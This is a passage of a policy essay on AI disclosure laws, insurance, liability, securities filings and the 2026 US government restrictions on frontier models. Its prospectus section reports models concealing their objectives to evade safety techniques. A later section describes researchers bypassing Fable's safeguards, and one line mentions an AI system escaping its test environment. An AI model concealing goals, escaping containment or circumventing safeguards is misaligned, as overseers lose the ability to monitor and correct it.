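So far insurers have mostly responded to AI by preparing to cover less AI-related damage. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let it reject a claim if someone alleged that AI was involved, even if it wasn't.

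ISO, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, has issued three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) cautioned that nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained permission for an exclusion but told regulators it had no current plans to apply it.

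*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August, and no product from the state-regulated market to replace the lost cover. Most policies still do not mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over claims. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

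A small specialist insurance market offers what supporters of disclosure want. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance, and underwriters at Beazley ask customers about their AI governance before agreeing to cover them. But these policies cover no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer.

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that the figure is disputed. That is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage the state laws count as catastrophic. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself, and Anthropic used its own resources to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. A developer that insures itself still has a reason to avoid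 losses, but no outside underwriter examines its safety.

CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental reason insurers struggle with AI. This supports a disclosure mandate for developers less than it seems to, because the missing facts are mostly about businesses that use AI. An insurer may not know which models a hospital runs, or whether a doctor checks the answers. The developer's safety framework does not contain that information, and the state laws on catastrophic risk do not require the hospital to publish it.

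Information also would not solve the problem of losses that happen together. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. If they all use the same model, and it has a 1 percent chance of failing everywhere at once, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer would owe either nothing or $10 billion. An insurer with $2 billion of capital could cover the independent accidents but not the shared failure, however much it knew about the model.

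Developers' contracts also push losses onto their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for some intellectual property claims. If a hospital paid OpenAI $2 million over that period and a model failure cost the hospital $50 million, OpenAI would normally owe it no more than $2 million. The hospital's insurer would therefore have a reason to study the model and could charge less if the hospital chose a safer one. Such discounts would give developers some reason to make safer models to attract customers, but only to prevent harm the hospital has to pay for.

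### Safety documents in court

Injured people can sue a developer even if nobody will insure it. In a negligence case, they have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a jury is unlikely to know what a careful AI developer does. Published safety frameworks let the jury compare the company's practices with those of other developers. If four of the five leading developers have outsiders test before release whether their models could help with biological weapons, the fifth will struggle to argue that such testing is impractical.

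Published plans can clarify a vague duty of reasonable care, like the one Ball opposed in SB 1047, without a legislature having to write the details. They also let the industry influence the standard courts will apply to it.

American courts do not have to accept an industry's own standard, though. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court held a tug owner responsible for barges that sank in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most other tugs had none either, but the court thought that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not escape liability just by showing that its rivals had made equally weak promises.

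A safety framework can also become evidence against the company that wrote it. If a developer promised a test, skipped it, and its model then harmed someone, the victim's lawyer can argue that the company thought the test necessary. Courts usually treat a broken company rule as evidence of carelessness but not as conclusive, because if it were conclusive, a company could protect itself by having no rules. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks, which may strengthen the victim's argument, although only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

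Proving that the broken promise caused the harm may be harder. Suppose the skipped test would have had a 30 percent chance of finding the fault. A plaintiff normally has to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury, so this plaintiff would probably lose, even with a clear breach. The framework would reveal the promise, but the plaintiff would need internal records and expert evidence to estimate the test's chance of finding the fault.

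Lawyers have begun to use such documents. In an amended complaint in October 2025, Adam Raine's parents cited successive versions of OpenAI's model specification to argue that the company had loosened its rules on conversations about suicide. In its November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California similarly compares OpenAI's conduct with the company's internal policies and public assurances. That case is too recent to show how much weight a court will give those policies and assurances.

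The prospect of a lawsuit can make developers less candid. If a developer reports that "our safeguards failed in 3 of 40 attempts", the public benefits, but plaintiffs can use the report to prove that the company knew about the weakness before anyone was hurt. The company's lawyers would prefer "we continue to improve our safeguards". The State of AI describes the same dilemma for Anthropic's share offering. Plaintiffs could quote frank warnings, while mild ones might contradict what the company's researchers had said publicly.

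A disclosure mandate reduces this problem only if it specifies which facts a company must report. Legislators could also limit how plaintiffs use certain reports. Federal courts already refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, partly because doing so would discourage repairs. A similar rule for reports of near misses might encourage honesty, but it would deprive people later injured by the same fault of useful evidence. The rule could protect the report but still let plaintiffs obtain the underlying test records.

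### What counts as material to an investor

Under securities law, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a proposal by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) for the Social Science Research Council, recommends applying this test to AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would explain which AI risks are material and prosecute misleading claims. Companies would have to report material AI incidents promptly and describe their AI governance every year. The proposal is modeled on a 2023 rule that gives companies four business days to report a cyberattack once they decide it is material.

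This should appeal to free-market analysts because it uses an existing agency and a familiar legal test. It also avoids arguments about computing thresholds, since a company would report how AI affected its operations, customers or finances.

Strauss and colleagues argue that current reporting is inadequate. They examined more than 7,800 company filings that mentioned AI and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. This suggests that companies may be hiding incidents but doesn't prove it, because they often file these notices to announce a product or a deal. The researchers also cite shareholder lawsuits over allegedly misleading statements about AI, which rose from 7 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, with another 12 in part of 2025.

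Materiality has a more basic limitation as a test for catastrophic risk, because it measures what matters to investors. Damage of $1 billion, the state laws' threshold for a catastrophe, would cost a company worth $1.5 trillion less than 0.07 percent of its value. A loss that small can still be material, for instance if it reveals a serious weakness in the company's main product, but an incident that killed members of the public and had little effect on the company's prospects might not be.

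Much of this disclosure also applies only to companies with publicly traded shares. When the proposal came out in October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private. Strauss and colleagues wanted Congress to reverse changes from 2012 that had made it easier for large companies to stay private. The gap narrowed in 2026 without a new law. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June, and Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI filed confidential papers with the SEC in June but said a listing "may be a while", partly because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Because the filing is confidential, it gives the public no information about OpenAI's risks.

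### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Its risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Anthropic warned in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It added that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, which might reduce its ability to measure their alignment. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a warning that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover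 a catastrophic incident.

The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called that last warning "a signal", as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*. Insurers evidently read such documents, but a warning that the risk may be too large to insure is as likely to make them withdraw as to help them set a price.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger considerably. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that it said little about risks to anyone but investors, and called for a second prospectus addressed to the public. Both complaints seem fair. A prospectus exists to warn people that they may lose their investment, and a long list of possible disasters also protects the company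 from shareholders who might later claim they weren't warned.

The warnings quoted above also give no probabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, but an investor cannot easily price that risk. If everyone dies, shareholders are no better off for having kept their money in a bank, so someone who cared only about returns would have no reason to pay less for the shares because of the risk of extinction. That investor would worry more about a smaller disaster that ruined the company but left its investors alive.

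### Whether share prices respond to safety information

Three weeks after it published the warnings, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The shares closed their first day of trading 17 percent above that price, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

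The warnings did not put off buyers, but this does not prove that investors ignored safety, because the price might have been higher without the warnings. Anthropic had also talked about catastrophic risk for years, so investors already knew much of what it told them.

There is better evidence that investors respond to other facts about the company. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4 percent on news of its third-quarter revenue. Before the prospectus came out, the research firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and expected to revise the score to between 5.5 and 8.5 once the prospectus revealed more about the founders' control and the status of the trust that helps govern the company. Analysts were therefore ready to use the disclosures, but these concerned growth and control, not the strength of the models' safeguards.

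Investors could respond to safety news without moving the share price enough for anyone to notice. Suppose a report convinced them that the chance of a disaster wiping out the company in the next year was 0.1 percentage points higher than they had thought. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is an expected loss of $1.5 billion, or 0.1 percent of the share price. The shares could move much further on an ordinary day for reasons unrelated to safety.

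Researchers could look at larger surprises, such as when a serious incident at a listed developer first becomes public, and compare the developer's share price with its rivals' over the next few days. Anthropic had been listed for only about two weeks by early December, which is too short for such a study. The effect of AI safety news is harder to detect in Google's or Microsoft's share price because so much of each company's value comes from other businesses. The mine-safety filings did change behaviour, but they contained inspectors' citations, while Anthropic's prospectus describes its risks in prose.

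### What the market-based proposal still needs

*AI Governance through Markets* proposes combining pressure from insurers and investors with audits and purchasing standards. Tomei and colleagues, one of whom was affiliated with the Mercatus Center, cite commercial property insurance as a precedent. When insurers raised premiums in areas prone to natural disasters, some owners replaced their roofs and made other improvements to lower their premiums.

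Property insurers can use decades of claims to estimate how much a new roof reduces storm damage, but AI insurers have few comparable claims. A building's owner also bears much of the loss if it is destroyed, while much of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on strangers. The proposal acknowledges some of the difficulties of insuring AI, including opaque models and failures that spread through many companies using the same model.

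Under the proposal's formula for investors, disclosure adds less to a company's value when investors are less averse to risk. The formula subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, equal to the spread of possible results multiplied by the investor's risk aversion. Suppose an AI company is expected to return $100 million, with a spread of $60 million, and disclosure cuts the spread to $20 million. For a cautious investor with a risk aversion of 0.5, the investment's value rises by $20 million, from $70 million to $90 million. For an enthusiastic investor with a risk aversion of 0.1, it rises by only $4 million, from $94 million to $98 million. Frontier developers have been raising record sums in a boom, when investors are enthusiastic and disclosure is worth less to the company.

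Each group that might use the disclosures would still need different information.

| User | What it can use now | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Safety frameworks and developers' own test results | Records of claims and near misses, common tests, and facts about how customers use AI |
| Courts | A published plan to compare with the company's conduct | Internal records, and evidence that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm |
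| Investors | Risk warnings and, for listed companies, reports of material events | Estimates of likelihood and cost, and reports of revealing incidents that are too small to be material |
| Corporate buyers | System cards | Test results for their own tasks, and contracts that make developers share the losses |

Private parties could collect some of this information. Insurers could pool their claims data, for example, and large buyers could require a common test. But few companies will voluntarily report near misses that might help a plaintiff, and neither insurers nor buyers have much reason to measure harm they will never have to pay for.

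CSIS therefore wants government to help create the insurance market. It proposes a federal database of AI incidents, licensed independent organisations to verify companies' claims, and a federal backstop, prepared in advance, for the largest losses. It models the backstop on a 1957 law under which the federal government backed nuclear operators after private insurers refused to cover them at an affordable price. A free-market analyst might readily accept the database, but the backstop would make taxpayers insure developers against catastrophe, giving them a strong reason to demand more control over how developers work.

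## Whether disclosure limits government control of AI or leads to more of it

Even a government that does not insure developers may demand control over them if their models can attack banks and power plants. Ball thinks a disclosure mandate can help keep the state's role small, while opponents expect it to lead to much heavier regulation.

### Two predictions about the state

In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (May 2026), Ball gave four reasons for regulating catastrophic risk, and thought a practical one might be the most important. He argued that national security agencies would never ignore a model that could serve as a weapon. Once they understood frontier AI, he feared, they would try to keep it for themselves and anyone they considered worthy. He called this "the ultimate dystopia to avoid" because it would give the state an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of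 the technology.

Many libertarians share this fear, but Ball complained that most had responded by denying that the risks exist. He thought that denial would help only briefly, and that sceptics of the state could define its role narrowly if they helped to write the rules. He quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who wanted governments to have "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control". According to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, many of Ball's former allies called him a turncoat after he argued for guardrails in a New York Times article he wrote with a former Biden adviser.

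Opponents argue that a reporting duty requires an office to receive the reports, legal definitions of the danger, and staff and auditors whose jobs depend on the system. They reason that having all of this in place makes it easier to impose a stricter rule when something goes wrong. Kristian Stout made a similar point about a voluntary federal review scheme, which he called "exactly the sort of thing that can grow teeth later", in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026).

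Some supporters of regulation also expect disclosure to lead to more government control, and they welcome it. Charlie Bullock, a co-author of *Radical Optionality*, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that even if officials ran a federal disclosure and audit scheme badly at first, it might be worth having the "statutory bones" in place for later.

The disagreement between Ball and his opponents can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that without a disclosure law, the government takes heavy control of AI after half of all serious AI crises and never takes it otherwise. With the law, it does so after only 30 percent of crises, because officials already have a calmer way to respond. But if no crisis occurs, the law has a 25 percent chance of growing into heavy control.

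The law reduces the chance of heavy control from 40 to 29 percent if a crisis is 80 percent likely, but raises it from 10 to 26 percent if a crisis is 20 percent likely. Two people who dislike state control equally can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the law if they disagree about how likely a crisis is.

### A federal mandate in exchange for a pause in state laws

Ball offered Congress a bargain in *Be It Enacted*, published soon after California enacted SB 53 in 2025. The federal government would impose two disclosure duties. Companies that spent heavily on AI research and development would have to publish how they tested for and limited frontier risks. Developers of language models with many monthly users would have to publish their model specifications, with an annex on any changes they made for children.

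Ball used two companies to explain the separate triggers. Character.AI makes popular companion chatbots, so parents have good reason to want its specification, but it probably spends too little on research to need a frontier safety plan. Safe Superintelligence spends large sums on research and intends to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence. The public has an obvious interest in its safety plan, but the company has no product that needs a specification.

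In return, for three years states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or disclosure. General laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would still apply to AI, as would ordinary liability. A state could still regulate how its therapists or schools used AI.

Developers would gain a single disclosure law and some relief from the many state bills. Free-market analysts would get a version of the "learning period" that Thierer had recommended to a House committee. The public would get a legal right to see model specifications, which none of the three state laws on catastrophic risk provides. But a strict libertarian could reasonably consider this a bad trade, because the pause in state laws would expire after three years while the federal duties would be permanent.

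Bullock objected that preemption works best when people already agree on the right rules. Ball admitted that no such agreement existed but argued that this was also a reason to stop states from legislating too early.

Other critics reject the idea of a trade. In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed a similar but broader bargain, the Great American AI Act. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a coalition letter, argues that Congress can require transparency whenever it likes and "should not have to buy" it with concessions. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn today's minimum protections into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some conservatives also dislike preemption. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter",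 as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports.

A bigger problem for Ball's prediction is that his bargain restrained only the states, although he feared federal security agencies most. None of the provisions he listed would have stopped a federal agency from restricting a model.

### The restrictions of 2026

The Trump administration at first opposed even mandatory disclosure. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded a Biden order requiring frontier developers to share safety test results with the government (Loesel, 2026). In early 2026 the White House told Republican legislators in Utah that their AI transparency bill was "unfixable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026).

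In April, Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. The White House soon asked the company not to give more customers access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. No law let the White House block the expansion, and Anthropic could in theory have refused. Ball called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

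On June 2 the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this scheme authorises a mandatory licence.

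Early readers disagreed about how much the order would change. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the administration was still reluctant to regulate. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the order's new arrangements "could harden into de facto compliance expectations", but events soon went further than either organization expected.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has much stronger safeguards and was for general use. Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

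Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If Anthropic is right, cutting off Fable did little to keep that knowledge from attackers.

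On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request.

Ball responded that month in another Hyperdimensional essay, *What Should Be Done*. He argued that the supposedly voluntary order had created an involuntary licensing system, and that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get a licence. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had some kind of safety standard. He also wrote that officials had hired a new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models, and fired him within days, and that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the crisis.

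He was right about the missing standard but too pessimistic about the releases. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the general release of GPT-5.6 on July 9. The public lost access to Fable for 19 days and waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. Ball pointed out that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months. If that period lasts 120 days, a 19-day suspension takes up about 16 percent of it.

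To restore access to Fable, Anthropic trained a new filter that, in more than 99 percent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon had found. The filter also rejects harmless coding requests more often, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable even harder to use for defence against hackers. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most important new models and their safeguards. The export controls therefore ended, but the company accepted closer government review before future releases. It also asked for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

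Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, made much the same charge as Ball. He called the result "a licensing system in disguise" and thought it might be worse than a formal one, because a statute would require published reasons and a chance to appeal. Although Londoño opposes licensing, he asked Congress to pass a law. Ball had predicted this reaction, recalling that even most hardcore libertarians in the cryptocurrency industry had come to prefer clear regulation to the Biden administration's unpredictable enforcement.

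### Ball's interest in the outcome

When Ball wrote the June essay, he was about to join OpenAI, and the government was restricting the company's newest model. That is a reason to be cautious about his warning that such restrictions could cause a market panic. In the essay, he called OpenAI his "future (but still not current) employer" and stressed that he was not giving its official or unofficial view.

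Ball's remedy is harder to attribute to his new job, because he had proposed something similar in April 2025. He wanted Congress to make the state disclosure laws national and add private auditors, licensed by the government, to check whether developers followed their own frameworks. He is, however, affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes such auditors.

Ball also differed from OpenAI on important details. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would eventually require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. Ball wanted to focus on the company more than on each model, and thought security agencies were badly suited to regulate. He suggested that certified developers might get some protection from liability, while OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors".

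A stronger objection is that Ball's own proposals became more restrictive over time. In 2024 he wanted developers to publish documents, with no official approval required until someone showed a need for it. By June 2026 one of his options was to require certification "in order to participate in the AI field", which would amount to a licence from a private body. He also thought the auditors, or perhaps a government agency, might eventually write the industry's safety standards. He would say that the danger had grown, but his opponents had predicted that disclosure would lead to something like this.

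### From documents to audits and approval

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their draft of the Great American AI Act two days after the executive order. The draft covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as the state laws. Bullock notes that it copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word.

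But it went further than the state laws. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, so a developer couldn't comply with an almost empty document. Auditors licensed by CAISI would examine each company twice a year. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. CAISI would get $100 million a year.

The Cato Institute was fairly positive about the draft. It thought companies would keep "wide latitude" as long as they planned for risks and told the truth, and that private auditors might protect them from officials who invented safety concerns to punish a firm they disliked. It worried that licensing the auditors would lead to regulatory capture. The draft would require CAISI to tell Congress about any gaps in its legal authority. That could be useful, but CAISI will probably find powers it lacks if it is told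 to look for them.

OpenAI's plan, published on the day of the executive order, also relied on the state laws. OpenAI called them the foundation for federal legislation, "not its endpoint", and proposed adding yearly audits and the CAISI evaluation. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Under the plan, Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks.

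In July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the developer's size. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the sponsors had narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill covered. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

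The White House then obtained a promise of audits from AI companies without going through Congress. On September 29 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The administration, which had fought state disclosure laws in March, was now asking for more than California's law requires, though without legal penalties.

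By early December, members of Congress had three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main requirements | Power over releases | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's bargain, 2025 | Published safety plans and model specifications | None | No new laws for developers on four subjects for three years |
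| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Documents of a minimum quality, and licensed auditors | No approval needed | Displaces laws on AI development for three years |
| OpenAI's plan, June 2026 | Published documents, yearly audits and government evaluation | Government can recommend changes | Displaces laws on the same risks |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, December 2026 | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws in place |
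| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Approval before an advanced model's release | Government must approve | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against others | Government can block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Leaves stronger laws in place |

The terms on offer to free-market analysts became much worse in little more than a year. Ball had proposed a three-year pause in state laws in exchange for two kinds of document. The December bills would let officials block a model and would not override stronger state laws. Ball can argue that his allies should have accepted the earlier offer. His opponents can reply that every version started with disclosure and each new one added to it.

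### Whether the disclosure laws caused the intervention

SB 53 had been in force for more than five months when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. That order of events fits the opponents' prediction, but other details count against it. The administration had opposed the state laws, used export-control powers unrelated to SB 53, and responded to a report from Amazon's researchers rather than to anything Anthropic had filed in California.

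New capabilities explain the timing much better, since the White House changed course within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Ball makes the same argument against the investor Marc Andreessen, who blames people who warned about AI risks for the government's response. Voluntary disclosure probably still played a part. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and a company that saw what followed might announce less next time. The government would probably have found out anyway, because NSA staff were testing the model.

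Events in Congress fit the opponents' prediction better. The FRONTIER Act, a bill with stronger powers, took definitions, thresholds and whole passages from the state laws. But new events also mattered. When the sponsors introduced the bill in July, Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had escaped from its developer's test environment that week, according to Trahan's office. Without the state laws, Congress would probably still have wanted to act, but it would have had less existing legislation to copy.

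The events of 2026 clearly support Ball's claim that the state would intervene. By May, this was easy to predict because the White House had already asked Anthropic to limit access to Mythos, but Ball had been making the argument since before then. His other claim, that defining a narrow role early would restrain the government, has not been properly tested, because Congress had not defined any role. The executive order came closest to a test, and the Commerce Department used a different power ten days later despite the order's promise about licensing.

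A federal disclosure law would have the same weakness if it left those other powers unchanged. To restrain the government, Congress would have to limit those powers directly, for instance by requiring an agency that restricts a model to publish its reasons, meet a deadline and allow an appeal. The agency would also need staff who could evaluate the evidence. A developer's safety framework would have been little help to officials in June if none of them could judge how serious Amazon's finding was.

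### Reporting duties in other industries

Medicines are the best example for those who expect disclosure rules to lead to more government control. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mostly required honest labels, and companies could sell new drugs without anyone's permission. By 1933 the FDA wanted more power and put together an exhibition of harmful products it could not keep off the market. Congress acted only in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people. Companies then had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required proof of effectiveness and explicit approval.

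The rules on company accounts became much heavier after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers to assess their companies' financial controls and created a board to inspect auditors. But the securities regulator still cannot stop a company from selling shares just because it thinks they are a bad investment.

Some disclosure duties have stayed light. The Toxics Release Inventory now covers more chemicals and industries, but after 40 years it still only requires reports, and separate laws limit pollution. In commercial space travel, Congress has repeatedly extended a 2004 restriction on regulating passenger safety, while operators must still tell passengers about the risks.

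Stout cites as precedent the government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s. The government restricted exports of strong encryption and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials unlock private messages. It eventually abandoned the chip and relaxed most of the export limits. Neither measure required disclosure, so the episode does not show that disclosure leads to control. It looks more like the events of June 2026, when security officials also turned to export controls.

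The government gained its biggest new powers over medicines and company accounts after public disasters or scandals. The FDA's campaign suggests that an existing agency can help bring about a stronger law, though the FDA waited five years for one. Several agencies now have an interest in frontier AI, and there has been a series of alarming incidents, so its regulation seems more likely to develop like that of medicines or company accounts than that of space travel.

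An expiry date might slow that growth. Most of the June draft's main provisions, including CAISI's new role, would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. The Cato Institute saw this as perhaps the draft's greatest weakness, because companies could not rely on the rules lasting. For someone who fears a permanent regulator, the expiry date is an advantage, because Congress would have to vote to keep CAISI's role. But it would also give CAISI a strong reason to emphasise every danger it found, since it would have three years to show that it was needed.
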